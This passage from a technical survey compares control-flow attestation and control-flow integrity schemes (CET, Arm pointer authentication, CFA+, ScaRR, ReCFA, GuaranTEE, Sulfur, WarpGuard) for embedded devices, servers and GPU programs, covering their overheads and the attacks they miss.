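This analysis is enough because Nexus runs its disk and network drivers as separate processes that others can reach only by sending messages. Before granting access, a component called a guard checks a formal proof that the labels satisfy the owner's requirement. Nexus can also export a label to a remote verifier as a signed certificate whose chain of signatures leads back to the TPM.

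In a demonstration social network, authorisation took about 1 millisecond, and 20 processor cycles when Nexus could reuse an earlier proof. Labels can become outdated. In an example from Sirer and colleagues, a label states that a user has filled less than 80% of their storage quota, which may stop being true while other programs still rely on the label.

The verifier must also trust IPCAnalyzer, and in this example it does so based on the program's hash. Nexus still uses hashes, but the verifier may need to approve only a few analysis programs instead of every application.

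### Trusting the runtime

Semantic attestation makes a similar exchange and relies on a very large component. The trusted code in PEARTS has 569 lines, while a production Java virtual machine has hundreds of thousands, many of them in C++. Java's memory checks prevent buffer overflows in the bytecode, but not in the virtual machine. An attacker who exploits an overflow in the virtual machine can make it report that any property holds, without changing its hash. Every security patch also changes the hash, so the verifier must still track updates, but for one runtime instead of many applications.

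Java programs can also call native libraries, which run directly on the processor. The virtual machine does not check their instructions, so a faulty or malicious library can overwrite the virtual machine's data. A report about the bytecode may be wrong as a result, even though the bytecode is harmless. Numerical programs are particularly exposed because they often do most of their computation in native libraries.

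WebAssembly can bring more of this code under a runtime's control. Developers can compile C, C++ and Rust programs to this portable bytecode, and several research runtimes execute it inside a trusted execution environment. Some of these runtimes attest little more than a hash. For example, WaTZ, a 2022 runtime for TrustZone, includes the hash of the loaded WebAssembly module in its evidence.

Even so, the verifier can infer more from that hash than from a native program's hash, because an attested runtime enforces WebAssembly's rules on every module. Return addresses are stored where the program cannot write, so an overflow in N3 can't redirect a return to N2. Calls through a pointer are less secure, because the runtime checks only that the chosen function has the expected type. An attacker could still replace `report` with `erase_log` in the earlier command handler example. Overflows can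 also corrupt a C program's ordinary data, so an attacker could change `auth` if it is stored in the module's memory.

AccTEE (2019) provides evidence about the run itself. It adds counters to a WebAssembly module and executes the module in an SGX enclave. The enclave signs a record of the resources used so that a cloud provider and its customer can agree on the bill. This record is harder to falsify than an ordinary usage log, but it would not reveal an attack that changes the module's output without changing the amount of work.

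## Attestation compared with enforcement

An attested WebAssembly runtime gives the verifier some assurance about a program's path without a log, because the runtime blocks certain jumps. The same reasoning applies to native code, and it seriously challenges control-flow attestation. Suppose a compiler adds checks that stop a program at any forbidden jump, and static attestation shows that the device loaded exactly this build. If the program then finishes and returns a result, the verifier can infer that every jump passed its check. A signed log of the jumps seems to add nothing, and it arrives only after an attack that the checks would have stopped.

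This argument assumes that the checks were switched on and that they catch every jump that matters.

### How a device checks its own jumps

Control-flow integrity gives each indirect jump a set of permitted destinations and stops the program if a jump would go anywhere else. Direct jumps need no check, because the destination is part of the instruction and write-or-execute protection keeps the attacker from changing it.

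This helps more when the sets are smaller. For the command handler in the section on verification, a coarse scheme permits the start of any function, a scheme based on types permits `report`, `pause` and `erase_log`, and a precise one permits only `report` and `pause`. For a function's return, even a precise set contains every place that calls the function. A shadow stack, which is a protected copy of the return addresses, reduces this set to the one correct address.

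Intel builds both kinds of check into its processors as Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET). The Linux kernel document *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack* describes how they work. On each call, the processor writes the return address to the normal stack and to a shadow stack that the program cannot modify directly. On each return, it compares the two copies and raises a fault if they differ. For indirect calls and jumps, the compiler marks the permitted entry points with a special instruction, often called a landing pad. The processor raises a fault if an indirect call or jump lands anywhere else. Arm and RISC-V have also defined hardware shadow stacks, according to a kernel patch archived by Patchew (2025).

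Arm's pointer authentication protects return addresses without keeping a second copy of them. The processor computes a short authentication code from the address, a secret key and a modifier, usually the stack pointer, and checks the code before returning. As Cirne explains, larger Arm processors store the code in the unused upper bits of the address, typically 16 to 24 bits on Linux, while microcontrollers use 32 bits in a separate register. An attacker who can read memory may be able to copy a signed address and reuse it when the stack pointer has the same value.

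Arm's branch target identification (BTI) uses landing pads like Intel's, with separate markers for calls and jumps. The check is coarse because an indirect call may go to any function that starts with a suitable marker. *On Bridging the Gap between Control Flow Integrity and Attestation Schemes* (Ammar, Abdelraoof and Vlasceanu, 2024) shows that BTI fails on a program much like the `auth` example. An overflow in the unprivileged routine makes that routine return into the privileged branch, just after a call, and the check passes because that point has a marker. A shadow stack would stop this attack.

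The program's hash also doesn't show whether the hardware checks were on. Shadow stacks on Linux need a suitable processor, kernel and libraries, and a boot parameter can turn them off for the whole machine. Tharwani (2026), in *A technical deep dive into Intel CET Implementation in Linux*, describes an environment setting that turns them off for a single program. The binary is the same either way, so the verifier needs evidence about the kernel, its boot settings and how the program was started. According to the kernel documentation, 64-bit Linux supports shadow stacks only for applications and landing pads only for the kernel. Applications therefore get no hardware check on calls through pointers.

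### Costs, trust and availability

| | Control-flow integrity | Control-flow attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a forbidden jump | Stops the program | Records the jump and usually lets the program continue |
| Time to detection | Usually immediate | After the report arrives and the verifier checks it |
| Must be trustworthy | The processor, the permitted sets, and usually the operating system | The processor, the root of trust and the verifier |
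| Network traffic | None | From one hash to a log much larger than the program |
| Added run time | 1.1% and 4.7% for Arm's microcontroller checks on two benchmark suites | Almost none with custom hardware, 67% for BLAST, several hundred percent for Enola |
| Availability | Standard feature of many recent processors | Mostly research prototypes for embedded devices |

The gap in overhead is too large to be explained entirely by the different processors and programs. Tharwani puts CET's overhead at zero because the checks run in parallel with execution, but gives no measurements.

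Attestation has an advantage over enforcement in protecting highly privileged code. Software checks rely on write-or-execute protection, which a compromised kernel can switch off. A separate root of trust can attest both the kernel's code and its execution path. Attestation has the same advantage on very small chips where all software has equal privileges.

Available protection is also not always used. In *On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice*, Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024) found that deployed systems lag far behind the research and that too few of them use control-flow integrity. Compatibility problems are part of the reason. Ammar and colleagues note in their survey that some schemes fail to compile programs such as the web server nginx correctly, and others stop legitimate programs by mistake.

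### A permitted path that nobody requested

Suppose the controller of an electronic lock handles commands in a loop:

```
repeat:  read the next command number from memory
         call table[number]      permitted: status, pause, unlock
```

The verifier sends three status requests. An attacker with a memory error changes the second command number before the handler reads it, and the path log contains this:

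```
handler → status → handler → unlock → handler → status → handler
```

Every local check passes. `unlock` starts with a landing pad, returns to its caller, and belongs in the permitted set because an authorised user may ask for it. No analysis of the program could remove this edge without breaking the lock. But the verifier requested the status three times, so it can recognise the second call as wrong.

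This is a simple case of control-flow bending, in which an attacker steers a program along permitted jumps into unintended behaviour. In *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015) tested six real programs under the strictest fixed sets of permitted jumps that would not break them. Powerful attacks remained possible in five. Adding a shadow stack stopped the attacker from running arbitrary code in three of the six programs but did not prevent every attack.

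A log can also reveal errors that involve no memory corruption. If a programmer reverses the test for a correct PIN, the lock opens when the PIN is wrong, and control-flow integrity does not flag the error because both branches are allowed. A verifier that knows which PINs users entered could detect the mistake from the path.

The device could in principle perform these checks itself, since it produces the log. The lock would need a protected list of authenticated requests and a rule that checks each call against it. The verifier's advantage is that it can use information the device lacks or cannot protect, such as what other devices did or which attacks became known later. It can also keep old logs and re-examine them. If it only replays the log against the graph and a shadow stack, as most published verifiers do, it will accept the unrequested `unlock` just as the device did.

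### When the report arrives too late

Cirne's tests of the RunPBA scheme include an attack against which a later report is of little help. The test program echoes what a user types into a serial console. It holds a secret in memory and has two buffer overflows. The exploits chain existing code to print the secret, then restore normal execution so that a later inspection finds nothing unusual. The attack succeeded with Arm's checks switched off, and the program carried on as before. When the checks were on, the processor raised a fault before the secret appeared.

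A path log would have recorded the forbidden jumps, and the attacker could not have erased them from the log by restoring the program. The verifier would detect the attack and could replace the secret. But the secret could already have leaked, because sending a 32-byte key over an ordinary serial line at 115,200 bits per second takes about 3 milliseconds, and TRACES added at least 12.5 milliseconds between a request and the final report. A faster verifier would not prevent the leak unless the device held back its output until the verifier had approved the path.

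Some schemes withhold output until the check passes. HPCCFA, for example, keeps an enclave's shared memory locked until its counts pass. Pott and colleagues still class it as attestation because it doesn't prevent the forbidden jump itself. The difference hardly matters for an output that can wait, such as a payment. But a motor command often can't wait, and the verifier can't reverse a dose that a syringe pump has already delivered.

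Ammar and colleagues warn in their survey that stopping a program abruptly may destabilise an autonomous system. A false alarm from a local check could shut down a drone's flight controller in mid-air, whereas one from a remote verifier at least leaves someone time to look at the evidence. ECFI, a scheme for industrial controllers, logs violations by default and makes stopping the program optional.

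### What the 2025 systematisation concluded

In the same survey, Ammar and colleagues conclude that the two approaches have different goals. Control-flow integrity detects violations on the device, while attestation gives another party evidence of how the program ran. They compare this to booting, where secure boot blocks unapproved code from starting and static attestation reports which code started.

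Attestation and enforcement overlap much more in their mechanisms than in their goals. Both add instructions to programs, use the same processor extensions and read the same tracing hardware. For example, some control-flow integrity schemes use Intel Processor Trace to record a program's recent path and a separate trusted module to check it.

Ammar and colleagues argue that attestation does more than move these checks to a more powerful machine, because a full log can reveal control-flow bending and logic errors that local checks miss, and can help trace an attack to its cause. They also think it is worth studying how to run attestation and enforcement on one device, such as by using local checks for returns and a log for other jumps, though the combined overhead could be too high.

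They argue for attestation largely from what a log could make possible, since they concede that nobody had demonstrated this benefit for complex attacks. SABRE's later tests don't settle the question, because a local check could have stopped every attack in them. The strongest case for a log is a harmful path made only of permitted jumps, but that case still lacks a convincing demonstration.

### Summarising the path in two registers with CFA+

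The survey's main example of a hybrid is CFA+, which its lead author developed with Abdelraoof and Vlasceanu at Huawei. CFA+ combines BTI with a running summary of the program's unfinished calls. The compiler gives most calls a 64-bit identifier and reserves two processor registers. The more important one is the state register, *S*. The program combines *S* with the call's identifier before the call and again after it, using exclusive-or, a bitwise operation that cancels out when applied twice. During execution,

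*S* = *ID*₁ ⊕ *ID*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *ID*ₙ

where 1 to *n* are the calls that have not yet returned. Take a program in which `main` calls A with identifier 5, and A calls B with identifier 9:

```
in A                       S = 5
in B                       S = 5 ⊕ 9  = 12
back in A                  S = 12 ⊕ 9 = 5

B returns to the wrong call site, whose identifier is 6:
                           S = 12 ⊕ 6 = 10
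```

The program also combines each return address with *S* before saving it, and reverses this before returning. If an attacker overwrites the saved address without accounting for *S*, the recovered address will probably have no landing pad, and the processor will raise a fault. If the attacker does account for *S* and reaches another landing pad, *S* takes a wrong value, as in the last line, and later returns tend to go to the wrong addresses. A function called through a pointer also checks the caller's identifier, which makes up for some of BTI's coarseness.

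CFA+ needs the processor to check that each return goes to a landing pad. Ammar and colleagues say that Arm's larger processors do this. On Arm's microcontrollers, which don't, the compiler would have to replace each return with an indirect jump.

The verifier receives the values of the two registers and the program's current position, signed through a Trusted Platform Module. It uses a constraint solver to search for a chain of calls that explains *S*, then checks that the program's position fits it. Most searches took a fraction of a second, but for the largest test program, a C compiler, they took up to 80 seconds.

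On average, CFA+ added 1.5% to run time and 22% to code size. ReCFA, an earlier attestation scheme for complex programs, added an average of 42.3% to run time on some benchmarks. Ammar and colleagues measured CFA+ in an emulator because they had no suitable Linux machine with BTI, and they expected lower overhead on real hardware.

The two registers contain far less information than a path log. Each completed call cancels out of *S*, so when `unlock` returns in the lock example, *S* has the same value as before the call. A report sent at that point looks the same whether or not the lock opened. Even a report sent during the call would describe a permitted chain.

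Different chains can also give the same *S*. The C compiler has about 2^59 possible paths, and Ammar and colleagues put the probability of a collision at about 3%. That figure is 2^59/2^64, the chance that one random value matches some legitimate path. If the paths' values behave like random numbers, about 2^53 pairs of paths share a value. Checking the program's position rules out some false matches, but the 3% figure still overstates the collision resistance.

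### Reporting faults with RunPBA

RunPBA records even less of the execution path. It runs on microcontrollers, relies on Arm's pointer authentication and branch target identification (BTI) for detection, and reports the result to a verifier. When a check fails, the processor switches to trusted firmware, which stores the fault's address and the processor's state where the compromised program can't reach them. The firmware then resets the device or holds it until someone has assessed the fault. An attacker who can trigger faults repeatedly could therefore keep the device out of service.

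RunPBA adds its evidence to the signed token that the firmware already produces for static attestation. One bit shows whether a check has failed, another shows whether RunPBA itself has malfunctioned, and the remaining bits show which of the processor's checks are on. A program's hash does not include these settings, but the token records them only at the moment of the report. An attacker who switched the checks off and on again between two reports would leave no trace in the token. Cirne considers this unlikely because it requires privileged access and a suitable sequence of existing instructions.

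The overheads given above for Arm's microcontroller checks do not cover the complete system, because the test board did not support the trusted firmware. Cirne also compiled the programs without optimisation and excluded from the averages any test that ran faster with the checks on. Programs that make many function calls slowed down most. In the suite with the higher average, a recursive calculation took 28% longer, though the median overhead was 1.5%.

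The stored fault address may help a developer find the bug, but it doesn't show how the program reached that address. An attack that passes the checks causes no fault. The unrequested `unlock` would produce a clean token, and so would an attack that calls existing functions in a harmful order, since each function starts with a valid landing pad.

### Memory-safe code as an alternative

Writing the program in a memory-safe language such as Rust or Go removes most of the bugs that these attacks need. If the unprivileged routine in the `auth` program checks the length of its input, an attacker can't use an overflow there to change a return address, the `auth` variable or a data pointer. Memory safety therefore covers more than control-flow integrity or path logs, which both miss the redirected data pointer. Rust's compiler proves many accesses safe in advance and inserts run-time checks for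 others, which add some overhead.

Enforcement also makes a static hash more informative. A verifier that can match the hash to a memory-safe build can rule out whole classes of attack without seeing the execution path. It has to trust the compiler and whoever vouches for the build, but it needs no log or model of normal behaviour.

The main obstacle is existing C and C++ code, which would take years to rewrite. Checked C, a safer dialect of C, is an easier option, but Ammar and colleagues say it gives only partial protection and has problems with older software. Rust programs can also contain sections marked unsafe, where the compiler relaxes some of its rules, and they often call C libraries. An overflow in such a library can still corrupt the whole program, much as native libraries can undermine a trusted language runtime.

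For new software, memory safety is therefore a better first step than a path log. For older C code, the processor's own checks add less overhead than a log and stop many attacks before they do harm. A log is most useful for faults that neither memory safety nor the processor's checks prevent, such as the reversed PIN test, which would open the lock for the wrong people in Rust as well as in C.

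## Control-flow attestation of server programs

Much of the C and C++ code not yet rewritten in memory-safe languages runs on servers, where control-flow attestation is harder than on embedded devices such as locks and pumps. A microcontroller often runs one program with a single thread, and the verifier knows what it asked the device to do. A web server runs many threads, spends much of its time in shared libraries, and handles requests from strangers, which the verifier has not seen. It also depends on an operating system that has millions of lines of code, can interrupt the server at any instruction, and can normally read and write all of the server's memory.

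### Interrupts inside a block

A path log relies on the processor executing every instruction in a basic block once it enters. An interrupt can break this rule, because the processor leaves the block to run a handler and then continues wherever the handler returns. The handler isn't part of the attested program, so its jumps don't appear in the log.

Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes (2023), in *ISC-FLAT*, show how an attacker who controls a timer and its handler can exploit this. In their example, the program logs the start and end of each block:

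```
block A starts                                   log: start of A
interrupt at 0x400, handler returns to 0x700, inside block B
B runs from 0x700 to 0x900
interrupt at 0x900, handler returns to 0x400
block A finishes                                 log: end of A
```

The log matches that of a normal run because execution never reached the logging instructions in block B. The attacker can repeat this trick to run fragments of the program in any order. Most earlier schemes for microcontrollers either assumed that no interrupts would occur or disabled them.

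Like the later scheme PEARTS, ISC-FLAT routes every interrupt through a trusted dispatcher in TrustZone's secure world, which saves the program's state and restores it afterwards. Before the untrusted handler runs, the dispatcher also makes the program's stack read-only and closes the log to new entries. If the handler never returns control, the device cannot produce a signed report. The dispatcher apparently leaves global variables unprotected, so a malicious handler could still corrupt them, but the scheme does not cover data-only attacks.

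This protection delays the response to an interrupt by 74 cycles, less than a microsecond on the 110 MHz test board. It adds about 0.1% or less to the run time at 1,000 interrupts per second, and 5.1 to 6.4 percentage points at 70,000. Logging takes longer, at 491 cycles per entry. However, ISC-FLAT is designed for a single core and attests one program at a time. On a server, the operating system's kernel saves and restores each program's state, so a server scheme must either trust the kernel or protect that state from it.

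### Segments between checkpoints in ScaRR

*ScaRR* (Toffalini, Losiouk and colleagues, 2018) trusts the kernel and is designed for complex systems such as virtual machines in a cloud, where a database of whole paths would be impossibly large. It cuts each run at checkpoints: the start and end of a thread, system calls, calls to library functions, and extra points in loops and recursive functions. For each segment, the prover reports the two checkpoints and a hash of the calls, returns and branches between them.

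The verifier stores only the valid segments. With a checkpoint after every ten branches, the earlier program with forty independent branches needs 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 database entries instead of about 1.1 trillion.

A run can be invalid even if each of its segments is valid. For example, if a program calls a printing function twice, an attacker can change the second call's return address so that the program repeats that call. The segment from one print to the next is in the database, and it connects correctly to the segment before it. ScaRR therefore stores the calls and returns in each segment, and the verifier uses them to maintain a shadow stack. In this example, the verifier rejects the run because the return does not match the latest call.

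Each pass through a loop is a segment, and the verifier accepts any number of passes. It would therefore miss a changed dose in the syringe pump, where the number of passes sets the dose.

Every report identifies its thread, and the verifier checks each thread separately. A single hash chain for all threads would not work, because two threads that make ten jumps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each order would produce a different hash. ScaRR also treats signal and exception handlers as separate threads, since they can start at almost any point in the program.

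On an Intel i7 machine, programs from the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmark suite produced 250,000 to 400,000 segment reports per second, and the verifier checked an average of 2 million per second. A million reports took up about 80 MB before compression, which reduced their size by more than 95% on average. Toffalini and colleagues do not report how much the programs slowed down, but the slowdown is probably large because the program makes a system call for every jump it records. They also tried putting the recorder in an SGX enclave, which was even slower because each exit from the enclave clears the processor's cache of address translations.

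### Ordinary binaries in ReCFA

*ReCFA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids ScaRR's need for a program's source code and a database of all its valid segments. It rewrites an ordinary x86-64 binary to record calls, returns and indirect jumps, and the prover sends a condensed log of these events.

1. The tool skips direct calls that always follow the previous event. If a program always calls `cadvise` after `showFileNames` returns, the verifier can fill in that call. This removed about 40% of the direct call sites.
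2. In loops and simple recursive functions, the program keeps one copy of each distinct sequence of events and discards repeats.
3. The prover replaces other repeated sequences with a marker and compresses the result.

The last two steps removed 93.2% of the recorded events, but discarding repeats loses information. In the electronic lock example, the log would record that the handler called `unlock` at least once, but not how many times or in what order relative to the status requests. ReCFA also leaves out conditional branches. Ammar and colleagues call a scheme fine-grained only if it records every control transfer, so by their definition ReCFA is coarse-grained.

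The verifier replays the log with a shadow stack and a graph that pairs indirect calls with functions by number of arguments. This was precise enough to detect the Control Jujutsu attacks on Apache and nginx and an exploit against the video tool ffmpeg. But it would still let an attacker substitute `erase_log` for `report`, because both functions take the same number of arguments.

On C programs from SPEC CPU 2006, ReCFA increased run time by an average of 42.3%. The worst case was a benchmark based on the GCC compiler, which took 6.9 seconds instead of 1.5. The verifier needed about 60 seconds to check that run, so it would fall steadily behind a service that behaved similarly.

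ReCFA trusts the kernel and guards the log with Intel's memory protection keys, which let a program lock regions of its own memory. Each piece of recording code makes system calls when it starts and ends, so that the kernel can detect a jump into the middle of it. However, the timings for a video-encoding benchmark imply that each event adds only about 6 nanoseconds, which is too short for even one system call, so the 42.3% figure probably excludes the time this protection takes.

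### Two enclaves on a cloud machine

A cloud customer may not want to trust the kernel or the machine's administrator. *GuaranTEE* (Morbitzer, Kopf and Zieris, 2022) runs the attested service in one SGX enclave and the verifier in another on the same machine. A client who hijacks the service therefore can't alter the verifier, and the administrator can't read or change either enclave's memory.

The service records an identifier at the start and end of each basic block. For indirect jumps and returns, it combines the identifier with the distance to the actual destination, so a jump into unrecorded code also changes the record. The service encrypts the identifiers in batches of 10,000 and passes them to the verifier through shared memory.

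An attacker who takes over the service might try to edit a batch before the service sends it. To prevent this, the service adds each identifier to a hash chain that begins with a secret, and it deletes the secret after the first step. The attacker can't recompute the chain without the earlier values. The verifier must also acknowledge every tenth batch, or the service stops. This exposes an administrator who blocks the batches, but a hijacked service could apparently still withhold its own batches. A batch takes roughly 19 requests to fill, at about 539 identifiers per request.

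The verifier compares each edge with a graph learned from test runs and keeps no shadow stack. An attacker can therefore combine the beginning of one valid path with the end of another if both pass through the same vulnerable block. Morbitzer and colleagues recommend the scheme for microservices, small programs with a single function, because tests are more likely to cover all their paths.

GuaranTEE's overhead differed widely between two tests in Microsoft's Azure cloud. On a suite of computing benchmarks, it added an average of 225 times the original run time. For a service that signs health certificates, the time per request rose only from 54.8 to 57.3 microseconds, about 5%. The service uses the OpenSSL library for encryption, and the small number of identifiers per request suggests that GuaranTEE did not record the library's own jumps. If so, the 5% is the overhead of recording only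 part of the work.

### A kernel that turns against the program

SGX keeps the kernel out of the program's memory. Yadav instead lets the program run as an ordinary process and restricts what a compromised kernel can do to it. To show that these restrictions are necessary, Yadav attacked a syringe pump program through a modified Linux kernel. One attack waited until the static check had passed, then duplicated the fluid-dispensing code. The pump delivered twice the requested dose, and the path log looked normal because the attack had not duplicated the logging instructions. In other attacks, the kernel edited the log, blocked calls to the secure world, or changed a return address while the program was paused.

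Yadav's defence, Sulfur, keeps the log, the program's saved registers and its messages to the secure world in the vault, a protected part of the program's own memory. Sulfur relies on an Arm feature called privileged access never, which raises a fault if the kernel uses ordinary instructions to access a program's memory. The kernel needs special instructions to copy data to and from programs, and Sulfur adds checks that stop these instructions from accessing the vault. Control-flow integrity in the kernel stops an attacker from jumping past the checks. A small monitor with higher privileges makes all changes to page tables and system settings, so the kernel can't switch the protections off.

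The program can also detect a blocked message. It sets a bit in the vault before calling the secure world, which clears the bit when the call arrives. If the bit is still set afterwards, the kernel did not deliver the call.

Sulfur adds an average of 1.95% to the run time of programs that BLAST already attests. Programs without attestation run 1.73% slower on the modified kernel.

The log does not record the kernel's execution. Yadav estimates that tracing a 1 MB write to disk would add about 415,000 events, and that interrupts and concurrent work would make them hard to interpret. A compromised kernel can therefore return false data from a system call, such as a wrong dose read from a file, without causing a forbidden jump.

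### Comparing the figures

| Scheme | What must be trusted | Tested on | Added run time | Recorded per second | Checked per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC-FLAT | TrustZone and about 550 lines of code | Three sensor and pump programs, 110 MHz Arm microcontroller | 4.5–19.3% at low interrupt rates | At most about 224,000 log entries | Not reported |
| ScaRR | The kernel | SPEC CPU 2017, Intel i7 | Not reported | 250,000–400,000 segments | 2 million segments |
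| ReCFA | The kernel and memory protection keys | SPEC CPU 2006, Intel Xeon cloud server | 42.3% on average | 28.2 million events | 1.03 million condensed events |
| GuaranTEE | SGX and the code in both enclaves | Computing benchmarks and a signing service, Azure | 225 times the original; 5% for the service | 9.9 million identifiers (service) | About 19 million identifiers, including decryption |
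| Sulfur | The monitor, the secure world and the kernel's built-in checks | Embench-IOT and other embedded programs, 64-bit Arm | 1.95% on top of existing attestation | Depends on BLAST's logging | – |

The schemes count different things, so we can't tell from these figures which is fastest. A ScaRR segment can contain several jumps, ReCFA ignores conditional branches, and GuaranTEE records two identifiers per block. Zhang and colleagues say that their speeds are not comparable with ScaRR's.

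The number of events per second also depends heavily on the program. Under ReCFA, the video encoder produced about 50 million events per second. A fluid simulation produced about 120 events in its 2.8-second run, too few to cause measurable overhead. GuaranTEE's two results differ by a factor of several thousand on the same type of machine.

Overhead also depends on the hardware. A switch into TrustZone's secure world and back took 190 microseconds on Yadav's Raspberry Pi 3 and 45 microseconds on the board used for OAT. On ISC-FLAT's microcontroller, the switch and the log entry together took about 4.5 microseconds. The same number of switches could therefore take about forty times as long on one board as on another. A fair ranking would require the same programs, inputs and machine, and the same rule for which jumps to record.

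### Which obstacles are fundamental

Shared libraries are mainly an engineering problem. ScaRR treats a library call as the end of a segment, and ReCFA doesn't instrument such calls, so an attack that stays inside a library can go unseen. Developers could instrument the libraries too, as Yadav did with a standard C library in preliminary tests, but this produces more events and requires a graph for every library version. Intel Processor Trace could record library code without changing it, but Toffalini and colleagues decided against it because it would tie ScaRR to one manufacturer and because earlier projects had lost trace data.

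Randomised memory addresses are easier to handle. ScaRR's kernel module translates addresses into fixed labels, and GuaranTEE assigns its identifiers when it compiles the program.

ReCFA's prototype doesn't support threads. Zhang and colleagues propose labelling events by thread, as ScaRR does with its reports, but separate logs still don't show how the threads' actions interleaved. Suppose one thread checks `auth` and another logs the user out just before the first runs the privileged routine. Both threads followed permitted paths, and only their relative timing was wrong. The prover could number events across all threads, but the threads would then have to coordinate constantly. The verifier would also need a rule for which orders are acceptable, which a control-flow graph doesn't contain.

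Missing and extra edges in the control-flow graph are partly unavoidable, because no analysis can determine exactly which jumps every possible program can make. Better analysis can still reduce these errors for a particular program, and splitting a service into small parts makes this easier.

Code generated at run time is a more direct obstacle. Many Java and JavaScript engines compile frequently used code into machine instructions while the program runs. The verifier can't prepare a hash or a graph for instructions that don't exist yet, and both ScaRR and ReCFA exclude such code. Rerunning the compiler may not reproduce the same instructions, because its output can depend on timing and earlier requests. GPU code that a driver compiles at run time poses the same problem.

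The prover could report each new piece of code as the engine creates it, along with a graph of its permitted jumps. The verifier would then have to analyse the code before accepting its output, or trust the compiler that supplied the graph. An attacker who had corrupted that compiler could supply malicious code and a graph that permits all of that code's jumps.

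## Control-flow attestation of GPU programs

A server program's path log covers only the code that runs on the CPU. If the program passes its heaviest calculations to a GPU, the log records the call to a launch function but not the code that ran on the GPU or the branches that code took.

### How a GPU runs a program

Every such application starts on the CPU, which NVIDIA's *Programming Model* calls the host. The host copies data into the GPU's memory and launches a kernel, a function that runs on the GPU (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). The launch sets the number of threads, which form thread blocks of equal size, and the blocks form a grid. A grid of 128 thread blocks with 256 threads each has 32,768 threads. They all run the same function, and each uses its position in the grid to find its share of the data, such as one pixel of an image.

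Each thread block runs on one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors. The hardware handles the block's threads in groups of 32, called warps, so the example launch has 1,024 warps. The threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time.

If a branch condition is true for only some threads in a warp, the warp diverges. The hardware runs the threads on one side of the branch while the others wait, then runs the other side. A 32-bit value called the active mask shows which threads are running.

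GPU kernels are usually written in C or C++, and a memory error in a kernel can redirect its execution.

### What SAGE checks before a launch

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, check a kernel before it starts, on a GPU that has no hardware root of trust.

1. The verifier, which runs in an SGX enclave on the host's CPU, loads a checking function onto the GPU and sends it random challenges.
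2. The function computes a checksum over its own code, using as much of the GPU as possible. The verifier measures how long this takes. A function that an attacker has modified should return a wrong checksum or a late one.
3. If the checksum is correct and on time, the two sides agree on a secret key. The function then computes a SHA-256 hash of the user's kernel together with a random number from the verifier.
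4. If the hash is correct, the checking function calls the kernel directly, so no other kernel can slip in first.

On an NVIDIA A100, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the verifier would reject any run slower than 0.4964 seconds. With one useless instruction added, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit, so the verifier caught the change.

That version lacked a defence against an attacker who runs a modified copy of the function while computing the checksum over the original. Adding the defence, which makes the function rewrite some of its own instructions, reduced the function's GPU usage to 75% of the peak and left spare capacity where an attacker could hide work. Another version brought usage back to 100%, but the verifier needed at least 497 seconds to compute the expected checksum.

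After the check, the user's kernel runs at full speed and nothing records its execution path. An approved kernel with a buffer overflow passes the check, and an attacker can then hijack it. Ivanov and colleagues say that control-flow integrity would need a separate system.

### Five attacks on a program that uses a GPU

In July 2026, Lindenmeier and colleagues, from NVIDIA and two British universities, presented WarpGuard, which follows execution on both the CPU and the GPU. In their example, a robot's host program chooses a neural network for the current task, launches it on the GPU and turns the result into a motor command. A separate safety monitor acts as the verifier and can stop the robot.

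| Attack | Example on the robot | Evidence that should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked host program | An overflow in the code that reads the sensors | A forbidden jump in the CPU path |
| Hijacked kernel | An overflow inside a GPU function | A forbidden jump in the GPU path |
| Modified kernel | The attacker edits the kernel's code in host memory before the launch | A hash that matches no approved kernel |
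| Substituted kernel | The host launches a navigation model in place of the obstacle detector | An approved hash at the wrong call site |
| Changed launch configuration | The host launches half as many thread blocks, so half the image goes unprocessed | A grid size that the policy does not permit |

The last three attacks can leave the CPU path unchanged because the host program handles kernels and launch sizes as data. On the GPU, a substituted kernel still follows its own control-flow graph, and the threads of a launch that is too small still follow theirs. Attesting the CPU and GPU separately would therefore miss both kernel substitution and undersized launches.

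### One record per warp

WarpGuard adds its recording code with *NVBit* (Villa, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019), a tool that inserts instructions into compiled GPU programs as they run. It doesn't need source code, so it also works on proprietary libraries. Each time a warp enters a basic block, its lowest-numbered active thread writes one record of 16 bytes on behalf of the whole warp:

| Size | Content |
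|---|---|
| 4 bytes | The function |
| 4 bytes | The position of the basic block in that function |
| 2 bytes | The streaming multiprocessor |
| 2 bytes | The warp's number on that multiprocessor |
| 4 bytes | The active mask |

Suppose a warp reaches a branch at the end of B1, where half its threads go to B2 and half to B3, and all of them continue at B4. The log looks like this:

```
Basic block    Active mask    Threads running
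B1             ffffffff       all 32
B2             0000ffff       0 to 15
B3             ffff0000       16 to 31
B4             ffffffff       all 32
```

These four records take up 64 bytes. If every thread wrote its own, there would be 96 records and 1,536 bytes.

The verifier checks that each basic block belongs to the kernel's graph and that each step follows an edge. It tracks diverged groups separately because adjacent records can come from different groups, so B2→B3 is not a real jump. It makes exceptions for the first record of a newly separated group and for the record where the threads rejoin. Because of the first exception, if an attack misdirected only some of a warp's threads, the verifier could mistake the first forbidden jump for ordinary divergence.

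Function returns are another weak point. The verifier keeps no shadow stack for GPU threads, so it accepts a return to the wrong caller.

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested the GPU check by reproducing a published attack. In the test kernel, the function `sum1` adds 1 to the values in a buffer, and an overflow in it sends execution to `sum2`, which adds 10. Both functions belong to the program, so the block check passed. The verifier raised an alarm because the graph has no edge from the return in `sum1` to `sum2`. The researchers had to add a call to `sum2` that never executes so that NVBit would instrument the function. Without that call, `sum2` would have run without writing any records.

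### How the verifier catches a legitimate but wrong kernel

A second tool, DynamoRIO, instruments the host program. Before each launch, it notes the CPU thread and the position of the call instruction. WarpGuard's prover then intercepts the launch and sends the verifier a launch record:

(*counter*, *kernel hash*, *configuration*, (*CPU thread*, *call site*))

The configuration contains the grid size and the thread block size. The counter increases with every launch, and the prover attaches it to the GPU records so that the verifier can match them to the right launch.

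The verifier has a combined graph made up of the host program's control-flow graph, a graph for each kernel, and a policy for each call site that lists the kernels and configurations it may launch. The verifier makes three checks.

1. The CPU records of each thread must follow the host program's graph.
2. Each launch record must satisfy the policy for its call site.
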